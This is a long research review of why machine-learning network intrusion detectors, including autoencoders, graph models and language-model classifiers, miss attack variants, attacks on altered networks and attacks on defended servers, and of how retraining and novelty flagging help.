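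Both zeros came from the random forest trained on CICIDS2018, which had scored perfectly on that dataset. It also missed every separate connection and every record from the two other programs. The researchers tested 24 combinations of delay, loss, corruption and duplication, so a recall of 0 suggests that the forest missed the attack under even the mildest of them. A single decision tree trained on the same data had a recall of 0.729.

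In the operating-system test, six of the ten models had a recall of exactly 0.750. They may all have missed the same quarter of the records, perhaps a group of connections that behaved differently under the newer system, but the paper doesn't show which records each model missed.

### No model was reliably better

The tests with other programs rule out a simple recommendation about which model to use. Gradient boosting on CICIDS2017 had caught 98.6% of the separate connections, but it caught at most 2.1% of the records from either of the other programs. The support vector machine and the neural network had missed all the separate connections on both benchmarks, but they caught between 21.4% and 94.1% of the records from the other programs.

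A detector's result on one unfamiliar variant therefore does little to predict its result on another. A designer who had tested only one variant would have picked the wrong model for the others.

Verkerken and colleagues got a similar result when they trained the five classifiers on a different dataset, with traffic from an Internet-of-Things network of smart devices, cameras, laptops and servers. Recall on the dataset's own SSH password guessing was between 0.983 and 1.000. When the researchers generated the attack themselves, with settings they believed to be different, four of the models caught none of the records. The decision tree still caught all of them, although it had been one of the three models that failed in both directions on the home network.

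This test provides weaker evidence than the others. The dataset's documentation doesn't record how its makers ran the attack, so the researchers could not regenerate the original attack as a control.

### When the same attack moves to another network

The results for altered network conditions suggest that detection can still work in a new environment if the attack itself stays the same. D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) had tested this on a larger scale in *Investigating Generalized Performance of Data-Constrained Supervised Machine Learning Models*. They trained a range of classifiers on each class of attack in CICIDS2018 and, without retraining, tested them on the corresponding class in CICIDS2017. For brute force, the three models that transferred best lost less than 5% in precision and recall.

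That is a much smaller loss than most models showed when the guesses moved to separate connections, even though the two datasets come from different networks. But D'hooge and colleagues chose those three models for how well they transferred, so an operator could not have identified them in advance. Across all the models, the researchers found the results erratic, and good performance on CICIDS2018 did not predict good performance on CICIDS2017.

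Both datasets used the same password-guessing program, so success in this test shows only that a model can recognise that program on another network. The features also included the initial forward window size, which may have helped some models if the attacking machines advertised similar window sizes in both datasets.

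## What happens to detection when a denial-of-service attack is run differently?

A flow record describes both directions of a connection, so it depends on the server as well as the attacker. This matters more for denial of service than for password guessing, because an overloaded server may reply late, close connections early or stop replying. The same attack program with the same settings can therefore produce quite different records against two servers.

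### The same attacks against another server

Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2022), in *Transferability of machine learning models learned from public intrusion detection datasets*, trained a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network on CICIDS2017's Wednesday traffic, which includes attacks from several denial-of-service programs. On test records held out from the same traffic, the three models had a recall of 0.97 to 0.99.

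The second test used USB-IDS-1, a dataset from the University of Sannio in Italy. In *USB-IDS-1*, Catillo, Ocone and colleagues (2021) recorded the configuration, defences and performance of the server under attack because public datasets may lack such details. The network had only three machines: a web server, an attacker and an ordinary client. The client sent 1,000 requests per second, and the researchers judged whether an attack was working by how many the server answered.

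Three of the four attacks also occur in CICIDS2017. Hulk floods a web server with requests, while Slowloris and Slowhttptest are slow attacks. The fourth attack, a flood of TCP connections, was new to the models. The researchers ran each attack for ten minutes against an undefended server, then repeated it with each of two defence modules. One module, a request filter, keeps a list of recent requests and their senders and uses it to decide whether to allow a new request. The other sets deadlines and minimum speeds for requests, and the server drops connections that don't meet them. (The full dataset has 16 combinations of attack and defence, according to the University of Sannio's *USB-IDS-1* page, and this study used 12.)

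The table gives the highest recall that any of the three models reached.

| Attack | No defence | Request filter | Request deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulk | 0.98 | 0.06 | About 0.98 |
| Slowloris | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Slowhttptest | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| TCP flood | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Even without defences, the models missed at least a fifth of the slow attacks' records, although they had trained on attacks of the same name. The decision tree found 79% of the Slowloris records but almost none of the Slowhttptest records, while the neural network found 70% of the Slowhttptest records and did badly on Slowloris.

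Detection of Hulk transferred well to the undefended server. Hulk randomizes the header values and web addresses in its requests so that signatures cannot match them, but this helps little against a detector that uses flow records.

### Why a server's defences can hide an attack

Each module reduced detection only of the attacks it acts on. The request filter cut the best recall for Hulk from 0.98 to 0.06 but did not affect detection of the slow attacks, while the deadlines reduced detection of the slow attacks but not of Hulk. The models, machines and attack programs stayed the same, so the modules almost certainly caused the drop.

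The way the modules work suggests an explanation, although Catillo and colleagues do not report which features changed. Suppose a Slowloris connection would stay open for 100 seconds on an undefended server, but a defended server closes it after 20. Slowloris reopens connections that the server closes, so the detector would receive five records of 20 seconds instead of one of 100. The attack would still occupy the server for most of that time, but the duration in each record, the best indicator of slow attacks in CICIDS2017, would fall by 80%.

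The request filter probably changes the server's side of the record instead. If the server refuses a request, it sends back a short error message or nothing, so the record contains fewer bytes from the server than if it had sent a page.

The attacks still did harm. With deadlines on, the server answered almost none of the client's requests during Slowloris, apart from brief recoveries. The request filter only delayed Hulk's effect. An administrator who turned on a module would have gained little protection and lost most of the alerts. Nobody in this experiment was trying to evade the detector, and the attacker did nothing differently.

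The lost alerts may matter less for denial of service than for password guessing, because a successful attack makes the website stop responding. Ordinary monitoring would reveal that, although the operator would still have to find the cause. A detector with low recall can also still raise many alerts. In a later recording by the same team, three minutes of Hulk produced about 80,000 records, so a recall of 0.06 would mean about 4,800 alerts. But the random forest's recall for Hulk with the filter on was 0, so it would have raised none.

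The comparison between CICIDS2017 and USB-IDS-1 is less clean than the one between defended and undefended servers, for three reasons:

- The researchers removed addresses, ports and timestamps but kept the initial window sizes, a possible shortcut that would explain some of the misses elsewhere.
- They used the original CICFlowMeter so that both datasets would have the same features. That version produces the leftover records that Engelen and colleagues found, and a detector that misses one of those has not missed much.
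- They assumed that CICIDS2017's makers used the web server's default configuration, without defences. But they also note that the deadline module is usually on by default, so the original slow attacks may have faced deadlines too.

The fault in CICFlowMeter could even account for part of the deadlines' effect, because a server that closes more connections produces more leftovers.

### The same attacks on five networks

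The Sannio team next kept the server the same and changed the network. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025), in *USB-IDS-TC*, recorded ordinary web traffic and four attacks on five simulated networks: office Wi-Fi, a branch office, two virtual private networks, and a deliberately poor connection that lost and corrupted packets. The attacks were Hulk, two versions of Slowloris, and slow POST, in which the client sends the body of a request very slowly. (Neither Sannio dataset includes clients that read slowly, the slow attack for which the TCP window matters most.)

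The researchers expected the network to matter because about 30% of CICFlowMeter's features measure timing. The network also changed how many records an attack produced. In three minutes, one version of Slowloris produced 4,072 records on the office Wi-Fi and 686 on the poor connection.

The researchers trained a decision tree on records from the office Wi-Fi to label each one as harmless or as one of the four attacks. On the same network, it recognised four of the five classes with a recall and precision of about 0.97 or better. On the branch-office network and one of the private networks, its recall for slow POST was 0.14. Yet the change of network moved the harmless and Hulk records only slightly in a two-dimensional plot. Small shifts can greatly change a decision tree's classifications if they move a feature across one of its thresholds.

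Despite a recall of 0.14, the tree may have detected the attack and labelled it as a different one. On the branch-office network, its false positive rate for Hulk was 0.55, so it labelled about 8,400 of the 15,211 non-Hulk records as Hulk. Only 1,725 of the 15,211 were harmless, so at least 6,600 of the mislabelled records were other attacks, and an operator would have received an alert for each of them.

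The tree labelled some attacks harmless on the poor connection, where the precision of its "harmless" label fell. The results clearly show that the network affects which attack label a model assigns. They are weaker evidence that the network causes models to miss attacks, because Catillo and colleagues do not report recall for all attacks combined.

The University of Sannio team later found a shortcut in this dataset. *Behind the scenes* (2026) reports that records from Slowhttptest, the program used for two of the four attacks, stood out by a single feature, the size of the largest packet from the attacker. The team traced this at least partly to a bug in the program's list of browser names, where missing commas presumably join several names into one very long HTTP header. The detector does not receive the header's text, but it does receive the packet size, which the text affects, so a model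 that relies on this feature has learned, at least in part, to recognise the bug. The university has since released a new version of the dataset.

### Learning one attack and meeting another

Testing a detector on one denial-of-service attack reveals little about how well it detects others. In *Evaluating the Generalization Gaps of Intrusion Detection Systems Across DoS Attack Variants* (2025), researchers trained a random forest and a neural network on 50,000 Hulk records and 50,000 harmless ones from CICIDS2017. They condensed the dataset's roughly 80 features into 19 combined ones, which kept 95% of the variation. Both models did very well on Hulk. The researchers then tested them on Slowloris, Slowhttptest and GoldenEye, which keeps connections alive to use up the server's resources.

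Half of the records in each test were attacks, so a detector that guessed would be right 50% of the time. With equal numbers of attack and harmless records, accuracy also gives the gap between recall and the false positive rate:

- recall − false positive rate = 2 × accuracy − 1

| Unfamiliar attack | Random forest: accuracy | Random forest: gap | Neural network: accuracy | Neural network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
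| GoldenEye | 76.1% | 0.52 | 71.1% | 0.42 |
| Slowloris | 60.3% | 0.21 | 49.7% | −0.01 |
| Slowhttptest | 61.2% | 0.22 | 50.3% | 0.01 |

The neural network was no better than guessing on either slow attack. The true performance is probably even lower, because the researchers chose each alert threshold to maximise accuracy on the test records, which an operator with no labelled examples of a new attack cannot do.

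Poor results on the slow attacks are not very surprising, since a flood and a slow attack reach the same goal by nearly opposite means. But the models also missed some unfamiliar attacks that overlapped with Hulk when the researchers plotted the records in two dimensions. The plot may have distorted the distances between records.

In *Detecting Novel Application Layer Cybervariants using Supervised Learning*, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) studied many more pairs of attacks, drawn from two datasets, CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018. They computed their own features from the packets with Zeek, an open-source network monitor that can read unencrypted web requests. Each record described one request and its response using 103 features, including the type of request, the length of the web address and the server's response code. These detectors therefore monitored some properties that flow records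 leave out.

The researchers trained four kinds of model on one attack at a time and tested them on the others. Some models transferred very well. In CICIDS2017, training on Hulk alone gave an F1 of 0.999 on another flooding program and 0.821 on GoldenEye.

When a model trained on one version of the attack detected a second version, a model trained on the second did not always detect the first, as with SSH password guessing on the home network. Suppose harmless sessions have at most 20 packets. A decision tree trained on an attack with 60 packets puts its threshold at 40, halfway between the two, so it also flags an attack with 200. A tree trained on the 200-packet attack puts its threshold at 110 and misses the 60-packet attack.

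Training on more attacks did not always help either. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained models on every combination of the other attacks, and the best result on GoldenEye in CICIDS2017 came from training on Hulk alone. For each of the six denial-of-service attacks in that dataset, they reported the highest score across 31 combinations and four models, so the figures are optimistic. Even so, the best F1 on Slowhttptest was only 0.399. On botnet traffic, the best F1 was 0.460 in CICIDS2017 and 0 in CICIDS2018.

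Some of the scores seem almost accidental. One simple model reached an F1 of 0.571 on password guessing against a website after training on that attack, but 0.967 after training only on cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in web pages.

Finally, the researchers trained models on each denial-of-service attack in the 2017 data and tested them on the 2018 data. The models rarely detected even the attack of the same name. Slowloris was the exception, and three of the four models scored high on it. An attack's name is therefore a poor guide to whether two recordings contain similar traffic. The attack programs may have differed in version or settings, or the servers may have responded differently.

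### Slowloris with other settings

Detection of Slowloris transferred between those two datasets, but not to the traffic that Verkerken and colleagues generated. They trained their usual five classifiers on CICIDS2017 and on a dataset from an Internet-of-Things network, then ran Slowloris in ConCap's simulated network.

| Training data | Recall on the dataset's own Slowloris | Recall on the new Slowloris traffic |
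|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0 for all five |
| Internet-of-Things dataset | 0.995 to 1.000 | 0 for all five |

This is the most uniform failure in the paper. For SSH password guessing, at least one model usually caught some of the unfamiliar traffic.

The variants changed the request headers, the pacing, the number of connections or the use of encryption. The paper's text mentions six variants for the CICIDS2017 test, but its appendix lists four. The paper gives one recall figure per classifier for all variants combined, so it does not isolate the effect of any single change, including the header change.

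The changed settings may not have caused the missed detections. One of the four listed variants is the program's default configuration, and the classifiers missed that too. The attack in CICIDS2017 may have used a different version of Slowloris, or its target server may have closed connections sooner or later than the one in ConCap. Verkerken and colleagues regenerated the original SSH attack as a control, but they report no such control for Slowloris. For the Internet-of-Things dataset, a control was again impossible because the documentation was too sparse.

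The random forest in the Sannio study, by contrast, caught 80% of Slowloris records from an unfamiliar network. That model had trained on several denial-of-service attacks, kept the initial window sizes and used the original CICFlowMeter. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and testing both sets of models on the same recordings could show which does.

*KnowML* (2025) reports failures closer to those that Verkerken and colleagues found. It tested nine combinations of model and feature set at a threshold that flagged at most 0.1% of harmless traffic. On Slowloris traffic from another Internet-of-Things dataset, the highest F1 was 0.057. On Slowhttptest traffic from CICIDS2017, one combination reached 0.312 and the other eight stayed below 0.03. The paper attributes such failures partly to designers' limited understanding of how attacks can vary. When its detectors took more variants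 into account, F1 rose above 0.9 on both attacks.

### Port scans and web fuzzing

Verkerken and colleagues tested models trained on CICIDS2017 against two other kinds of attack, port scanning and web fuzzing. In web fuzzing, a program sends a website many guessed or unusual requests to find hidden pages or faults.

| Attack | Recall on the dataset's own attack | Recall on the variants |
|---|---|---|
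| Port scanning | 0.992 to 1.000 | 0.574 to 0.706 |
| Web fuzzing | 0.952 to 1.000 | 0.200 for three models, 0 for two |

Recall fell much less for port scanning. Verkerken and colleagues explain that some of their scans resembled those in CICIDS2017, so the detectors had suitable examples. Average recall therefore depends heavily on which scans the researchers chose, and would have been higher with more scans like those in CICIDS2017.

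Both tests also seem to use very few records. The five port-scanning results match 39/68, 43/68 (twice), 47/68 and 48/68 to four decimal places, so that test may have contained only 68 records. If so, each record changes recall by about 1.5 percentage points, and the best model would have detected nine more records than the worst.

The fuzzing test may be even smaller. A recall of 0.2000 could mean one detection in five records, although any multiple of five could give the same figure. On the dataset's own fuzzing traffic, one result of 0.9524 and a false positive rate of 0.0476 equal 20/21 and 1/21, which suggests few records there too. The fuzzing results fit the general pattern of lower recall on variants, but they are too imprecise to show how large the drop is or which model performs best.

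### Evasion or poor generalisation?

These experiments changed different things, and an attacker could control only some of them.

| Experiment | What changed | Could an attacker make the change? |
|---|---|---|
| USB-IDS-1 | The server's defences | No, the server's administrator decides |
| USB-IDS-TC | The network's speed and reliability | Partly, by connecting from elsewhere |
| Training on one attack and testing on another | The kind of attack or the program | Yes |
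| Slowloris, port scanning and fuzzing | Settings or programs on the attacking host | Yes |

The evidence for poor generalisation is strong. Several teams found it with different models, feature sets and recordings, and the USB-IDS-1 experiment comes close to isolating one cause. A detector can lose most of its recall because an administrator changed the server's configuration, even if attackers behave exactly as before. A security team that tests a detector only by varying the attack would miss this.

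There is less evidence on deliberate evasion. An attacker can switch from Hulk to Slowloris without extra access, but studies that trained on Hulk alone exaggerate the benefit of switching, because a detector trained on all of CICIDS2017 has examples of both. Such a detector is more likely to miss a form of Slowloris that the dataset lacks, and only Verkerken and colleagues tested this as deliberate evasion.

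Verkerken and colleagues' definition of a host-space perturbation requires the alternative method to achieve the same goal as the original attack. This is fairly easy to check for a port scan, which either returns a list of services or does not. A slow denial-of-service attack succeeds only if it occupies enough connections for long enough, so changing its pacing or the number of connections could weaken it. The Sannio team measured how many requests the server still answered during each attack. Verkerken and colleagues report no such measurement for Slowloris, so their results do not show that every variant the detectors missed would have made the server unavailable.

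## Do anomaly detectors, deep networks or language models see more?

Most of the detectors that missed the SSH variant were standard classifiers that judged one flow record at a time. A more capable model might make better use of those records, but no model can distinguish an attack from harmless traffic if their records are identical. A detector that reads packets or considers many connections together receives different information, so it might detect attacks that no model could detect from individual flow records.

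### Three more models on the same records

Verkerken and colleagues repeated their CICIDS2017 experiment with three more complex models. As before, the example attacks were SSH password guessing on shared connections, and the variant used a separate connection for each guess.

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier items. The language model was ChatGPT 5.4, the best available in March 2026. The researchers put example records of both classes in its prompt and asked it to classify new ones, without training it themselves.

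| Model | Recall, shared connections | Recall, separate connections | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.998 | 0 | 0.26% |
| Recurrent network | 0.990 | 0 | Below 0.01% |
| Language model | 0.995 | 0 | Below 0.01% |

A recurrent network could in principle detect that one machine keeps reconnecting, but only if it receives that machine's records in sequence. The paper does not describe grouping records by machine, so the result is weak evidence of what a recurrent network could do with a connection history.

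The language-model result is dated, since newer models have replaced ChatGPT 5.4, and it depends on the prompt. Without examples, the model classified every record as harmless. Its general knowledge of SSH attacks may not have helped much. If the researchers prepared the prompt like their other data, with broad categories in place of port numbers, the model had no port number to identify a connection to an SSH server.

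Greater complexity alone was not enough in these tests, but they cover one dataset and one variant, and Verkerken and colleagues do not generalise from them.

### How an autoencoder scores novelty

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a record's n feature values into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder tries to recover the original values from that list. Because the short list cannot hold everything, the network has to learn regularities in its training records, which are usually all harmless. The score is the average squared difference between the original values, x, and the reconstructed ones, x̂:

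- error = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

An autoencoder-based detector raises an alert when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses an autoencoder to check traffic that another model has passed, and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of errors on validation data. If those data are all harmless, about 5% of similar harmless traffic will trigger false alarms. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

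An attack can stay below the threshold because it resembles harmless traffic. Averaging the error across features can also hide an attack that is unusual in only a few of them. Suppose a detector has 80 features and a threshold of 0.05. If the autoencoder is off by 1 on one feature and reconstructs the other 79 perfectly, the average error is 1/80, or 0.0125, and the detector raises no alert.

A record can be very unlike the training data and still have a low reconstruction error. For example, a hypothetical detector might use two features, packets sent and packets received, which are equal and between 5 and 20 in every harmless session. An autoencoder can compress each session to the average of the two values and reconstruct both from it.

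| Packets sent | Packets received | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 and 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 and 15 | 25 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 and 500 | 0 |

The autoencoder has learned that the values should match but not that they should be small, so the session with 500 packets each way gets a perfect score. A simple range check on each feature would have flagged it.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that linear autoencoders always reconstruct some inputs with zero error, at any distance from the training data. For the non-linear autoencoders that people use in practice, the evidence is mostly experimental. Some reconstructed points far outside the training data almost perfectly, and others did so for points between two groups of normal examples. In a test on handwritten digits, an artificial image that resembled none of the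 training digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47.

Whether the problem appeared depended on which digits counted as normal and on the network's random starting values. Bouman and Heskes also searched for these failures deliberately, on images and small artificial datasets, so their results do not show how often a real network attack would fall into such a region.

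It is unclear which explanation applies to the SSH variant. Shared connections last longer and have more packets than separate ones, so they may just be further from ordinary traffic. Verkerken and colleagues do not report the reconstruction errors or say whether they trained their autoencoder only on harmless records. Measuring how far the variant's records lie from the nearest harmless ones would help settle the question.

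### A language model against gradient boosting

In their study of shortcuts in UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2018, Atif and Ali also compared gradient boosting with RoBERTa, a small language model that they fine-tuned on labelled flow records. Since RoBERTa reads text, they wrote each record as a list of feature names and values. Both models received the same 29 features, which excluded ports and window sizes, and equal numbers of attack and harmless records.

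They tested each model on the network it had learned from, on the other network, and on altered attack records. To simulate evasion, they moved the feature values of attacks in UNSW-NB15 towards those of the average harmless record. The table includes the results for moving them halfway. Some of its figures are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Test | Gradient boosting: recall | Gradient boosting: false positive rate | RoBERTa: recall | RoBERTa: false positive rate |
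|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, same network | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Trained on UNSW-NB15, tested on CICIDS2018 | 87.1% | 27.5% | 87.1% | 77.6% |
| Trained on CICIDS2018, tested on UNSW-NB15 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| UNSW-NB15, altered attacks | 63% | 0.6% | 90% | 0.8% |

The two models performed about equally well on the network they were trained on. When trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CICIDS2018, they found the same share of attacks, but RoBERTa also flagged 38,780 of the 50,000 harmless records. Neither model was useful when trained on CICIDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15.

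RoBERTa did much better than gradient boosting on the altered attacks. Its F1 stayed at or above 0.888 over the range of changes the researchers consider valid, while gradient boosting's fell as low as 0.619. Atif and Ali suggest that a decision tree's output changes abruptly when a value crosses a threshold, and that the feature names in RoBERTa's input may make it more stable. They did not test either explanation.

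The researchers perturbed the feature values directly and did not run an altered attack. They kept counts to whole numbers and ruled out negative values, but some of the changes may still be impossible in practice. For that reason they describe the results as an upper bound on robustness, but the figures are not a bound in either direction. Impossible changes would, if anything, make the detectors look weaker than they are. The figures could also overstate robustness, because a better-chosen alteration might evade the detectors more often.

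The RoBERTa figures also come from a single training run for each dataset. Gradient boosting processed about 5,800 times as many records per second as RoBERTa, which matters for a detector that has to keep up with a busy network.

Another study of simulated evasion found no general advantage for language models. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, tested seven language models on five datasets, changing only features that the attacker's machine sets directly. On all five datasets, the changes misled the language models more often than they misled two conventional models on average. Compared with the gradient-boosting model alone, the language models did worse on two datasets, about equally well on two and better on one.

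Li did not check whether the altered attacks would still work. The success rate also seems to count harmless records that became false alarms, so it does not directly measure missed attacks. Together, the two studies suggest that the ranking depends on the dataset, the kind of change and the model chosen for comparison.

Giving a model more information may help more than using a larger model. Atif and Ali discuss a 2024 study by Bui, Boffa and colleagues, who fine-tuned the language model BERT on packet content, addresses and ports. BERT's accuracy was 88% on familiar attacks and 73% on later ones. Adding the name of each event as an input raised these figures to 98% and 79%, though accuracy still dropped on later attacks. Replacing BERT with the much larger Mistral-7B brought no measurable gain.

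### What packets and graphs add

All the detectors that Verkerken and colleagues tested used flow records. Detectors with other inputs can recover some of what those records leave out.

| Input | What it adds to a single flow record | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sequence | The order, direction, size and timing of individual packets | Packet content and other connections |
| Raw packet bytes | Every visible header field and any unencrypted content | Encrypted content and other connections |
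| Graph of flow records | Which machines communicate, and the connections they have in common | Packet order and content |

A detector that reads packet headers can track the TCP receive window throughout a connection, so it could detect a slow reader's window shrinking. It could also distinguish two connections whose packets have the same sizes in a different order. *A-THENA* (2026) describes a detector for smart devices that works on raw packet bytes, with no predefined features.

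Packet inspection takes more processing power, can overload the system, and exposes confidential content, according to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025). Encryption also limits what the detector can read. *ProtoTab* (2026) reports that with the newest web encryption, an observer can still see general protocol headers and the order, direction, and timing of packets.

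Pre-training on large amounts of traffic does not remove this limit. *The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (2026) treats pre-training as a way of learning from packet bytes, not as a separate kind of input. A pre-trained model may interpret the visible bytes better, but it cannot read the HTTP headers inside an encrypted request.

Raw bytes also give a model more shortcuts to learn. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that pre-trained models have relied on an optional TCP timestamp to identify mobile apps. It also warns about low-level fields that reflect the recording environment, which could include the TCP window. *ProtoTab* cites reassessments in which controlling for shortcuts and for overlap between training and test data cut the accuracy of representative models by more than 20 percentage points. Those models identified applications and other kinds of encrypted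 traffic, so the drop may be larger or smaller in intrusion detection.

*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that most research still analyzes flows one at a time, although the evidence of an attack may be spread over time and across several machines. Graph-based detectors address this gap. For example, the model proposed in *Unveiling the potential of Graph Neural Networks for robust Intrusion Detection* (Pujol-Perich, Suárez-Varela and colleagues, 2021) also learns from relations between flows, such as the machines they share.

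In a typical design, each endpoint is a node and each flow record is an edge between two nodes. The model combines a record's features with information from neighbouring edges, then classifies the record. Many similar connections to one login server can therefore count as evidence of an attack even if each looks harmless. The model uses addresses to link records but does not need their values as features, which reduces the risk that it memorises the attacker's address.

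Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024), in *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that detectors based on graph neural networks resist changes to flow features better than conventional ones but are vulnerable to changes in the graph. Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, confirmed the weakness on two datasets. In the most extreme case they highlight, a detector found every record of one botnet in unaltered data, but only 2.7% on average after the researchers added harmless connections from infected machines. Training on altered graphs raised this to 92.6%. The researchers inserted the connections into recorded data, so the results may differ on a live network.

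Verkerken and colleagues suggest that graph-based detectors might be unaffected by the SSH variant, because the same two machines communicate in both versions, but they did not test any such detector. Their suggestion is plausible for a graph that records only which machines are in contact. In the design that Galli and colleagues used, however, every flow is an edge with its own features, and a node is an address combined with a port. The attack makes almost six times as many connections when each guess has its own, so this graph would have correspondingly more edges, and their features would change too. The additional edges might make the attack easier to detect.

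### Which misses could a better model repair?

In the CICIDS2017 tests, gradient boosting caught nearly all of the separate connections, so the flow records contained enough information to detect them. When Verkerken and colleagues added examples of the missed attacks to the training data of their five main classifiers, recall rose above 99.9% and performance on the original data did not fall. A model that generalised better might have caught the variant without those examples. A language model might also make up for missing examples with knowledge from its earlier training, although ChatGPT 5.4 did not do so here.

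If a retrained detector catches the variant, that shows only that the variant differs from the harmless traffic in the dataset, and CICIDS2017 contains very few ordinary logins to the services under attack. On a company network, an employee who mistypes a password once and then disconnects could produce the same record as an attacker who makes a single guess. If so, neither a larger neural network nor a newer language model could use that record to distinguish the employee from the attacker.

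Suppose employees' machines on a network never make more than five failed connections in ten minutes, while an attacking machine makes hundreds. A single threshold on each machine's count of recent failed connections would be enough to separate them. A language model could do the same if its prompt contained all of a machine's recent records, but the improvement would come from the additional records.

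## What can defenders do about the gaps?

Retraining may be enough if a detector only lacks examples of an attack. If an attack and harmless traffic produce the same record, defenders need either information from another source or a limit on the server that works without recognising the attack.

### Retraining on variants

Verkerken and colleagues restored their detectors' recall to above 0.999 by adding 80% of each variant's records to the training data and retraining. They tested the detectors on the other 20%.

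The test was easy because the training and test records came from the same recordings and were probably very similar. It shows that a detector can learn a variant once someone has recorded it, but not that the detector will catch new variants. The researchers warn that one round of retraining cannot protect against every variant.

Adding every known variant to the training data may not work either. Verkerken and colleagues suspect that this could make a model worse at detecting other kinds of attack, which they call "self poisoning", but they have not tested it. They suggest working out how each change on the attacker's machine affects the features, because variants with similar effects may need only one set of training examples. The choice of examples can matter a good deal. For two of the models on the home network, separate SSH connections were much better training examples than shared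 ones.

Homoliak and colleagues found that retraining can also help with changes absent from the training data. Their dataset covered six vulnerable services, with 162 unaltered attack connections, 478 altered ones and 10,805 harmless ones. The table gives recall on altered and unaltered attacks combined, before and after the researchers added altered attacks to the training data.

| Classifier | Before retraining | Retrained, same features | Retrained, newly chosen features |
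|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 26.3% | 80.3% | 99.5% |
| Decision tree | 52.0% | 67.3% | 98.4% |
| Naive Bayes, flexible version | 64.4% | 93.3% | 98.8% |
| Logistic regression | 66.3% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| Naive Bayes, simple version | 86.1% | 60.3% | 98.6% |

(The paper puts the smallest gain at 4 percentage points, not the 12 in this table, because it gives two different starting values for the simple naive Bayes model.)

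Much of the improvement came from choosing new features. Retraining the simple naive Bayes model with the old features lowered its recall, although its false positive rate also fell.

The researchers then trained the classifiers with one family of changes left out at a time and tested them on the omitted family. Averaged over the five classifiers, recall was above 97% for six of the seven families and 81% for the seventh. The researchers attribute the lower recall to the classifiers' reliance on features that the seventh family affected.

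These results look much better than those for the SSH variant, but the models in the two studies had different tasks. Verkerken's models were trained on one form of the attack and tested on another. Homoliak's were trained on six families of changes and tested on the seventh. Some of the training attacks combined several kinds of change, so the training data included changes similar to those in most of the excluded families. The only family without similar changes in the training data had the lowest recall. Homoliak's team also chose the features using the whole dataset, including the attacks they later left out, which an operator facing a new attack could not do.

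Retraining Verkerken's models on some variants and testing them on the others would be a fairer comparison, but the paper does not report such a test. Homoliak and colleagues recommend retraining whenever a new kind of alteration becomes known.

Their study also provides little information about password guessing. Some of their attacks began with it, but they labelled those connections harmless because each one looked like an ordinary failed login.

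Retraining added 120 false alarms per 100,000 harmless connections for the support vector machine and 1,480 for logistic regression. The researchers had sent some harmless traffic through the same altered network. Without this traffic, a classifier could have learned to flag any connection with delayed or lost packets, including those of users with poor internet access.

### Flagging unfamiliar traffic

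A detector could also report that an input is too unfamiliar for its verdict to be reliable, which would not require a recording of each variant. Matejek, Gehani and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-NID*, built such a system for individual packets:

1. The system reads up to 1,500 bytes of a packet's content, along with its length, broad port categories and TCP control flags. It skips packets without content.
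2. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, labels the packet as harmless or as an attack.
3. A second model takes the numbers from one of the transformer's inner layers and estimates how common such numbers were among training packets with that label.
4. If they were rare, the system flags the packet as unfamiliar, whichever label the transformer gave it.

The second model is a normalizing flow. It learns a reversible function g that turns the inner-layer numbers, h, into values z that follow a bell curve, for which probabilities are easy to calculate. The probability density of h is then

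- log p(h) = log p(z) + log |det(∂g/∂h)|, where z = g(h)

The last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around h. The lower p(h) is, the less familiar the packet.

To simulate new attacks, Matejek and colleagues removed one attack at a time from the CICIDS2017 training data. One of their ordinary classifiers found 99.98% of the SSH password-guessing packets when it was trained with that attack, and 0.27% when it was trained without it. The researchers then tested the second model on three attacks the classifier had largely missed. The table gives the results at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar packets. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

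| Attack absent from training | Attack packets flagged | Familiar packets per attack packet in the test | Familiar packets flagged for each attack packet flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | 100% | 1,624 | 81 |
| SSH password guessing | 100% | 646 | 32 |
| Infiltration | 78% | 1,954 | 125 |

A normalizing flow that modeled the transformer's inner layers detected the attack packets very well. The transformer's own confidence score detected at most 3.4% of them at the same threshold, so the inner layers held information that the score did not reflect. A simpler statistical model of the same layers detected between 71% and 100%, which suggests that the normalizing flow is helpful but not essential.

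However, the false alarms are a serious problem. The test contained about 29 million familiar packets, recorded over five days on a small network, and falsely flagging 5% of them produces about 1.46 million false alarms. The SSH attack contributed 45,123 packets, so an analyst who picked a flagged packet at random would have a 3% chance of finding one from that attack.

Grouping the flags by connection or by machine would shorten the list, but the researchers don't report by how much. The threshold would have to flag only about 0.15% of familiar traffic to keep the flags to one familiar packet for each SSH attack packet. They don't report recall at that level.

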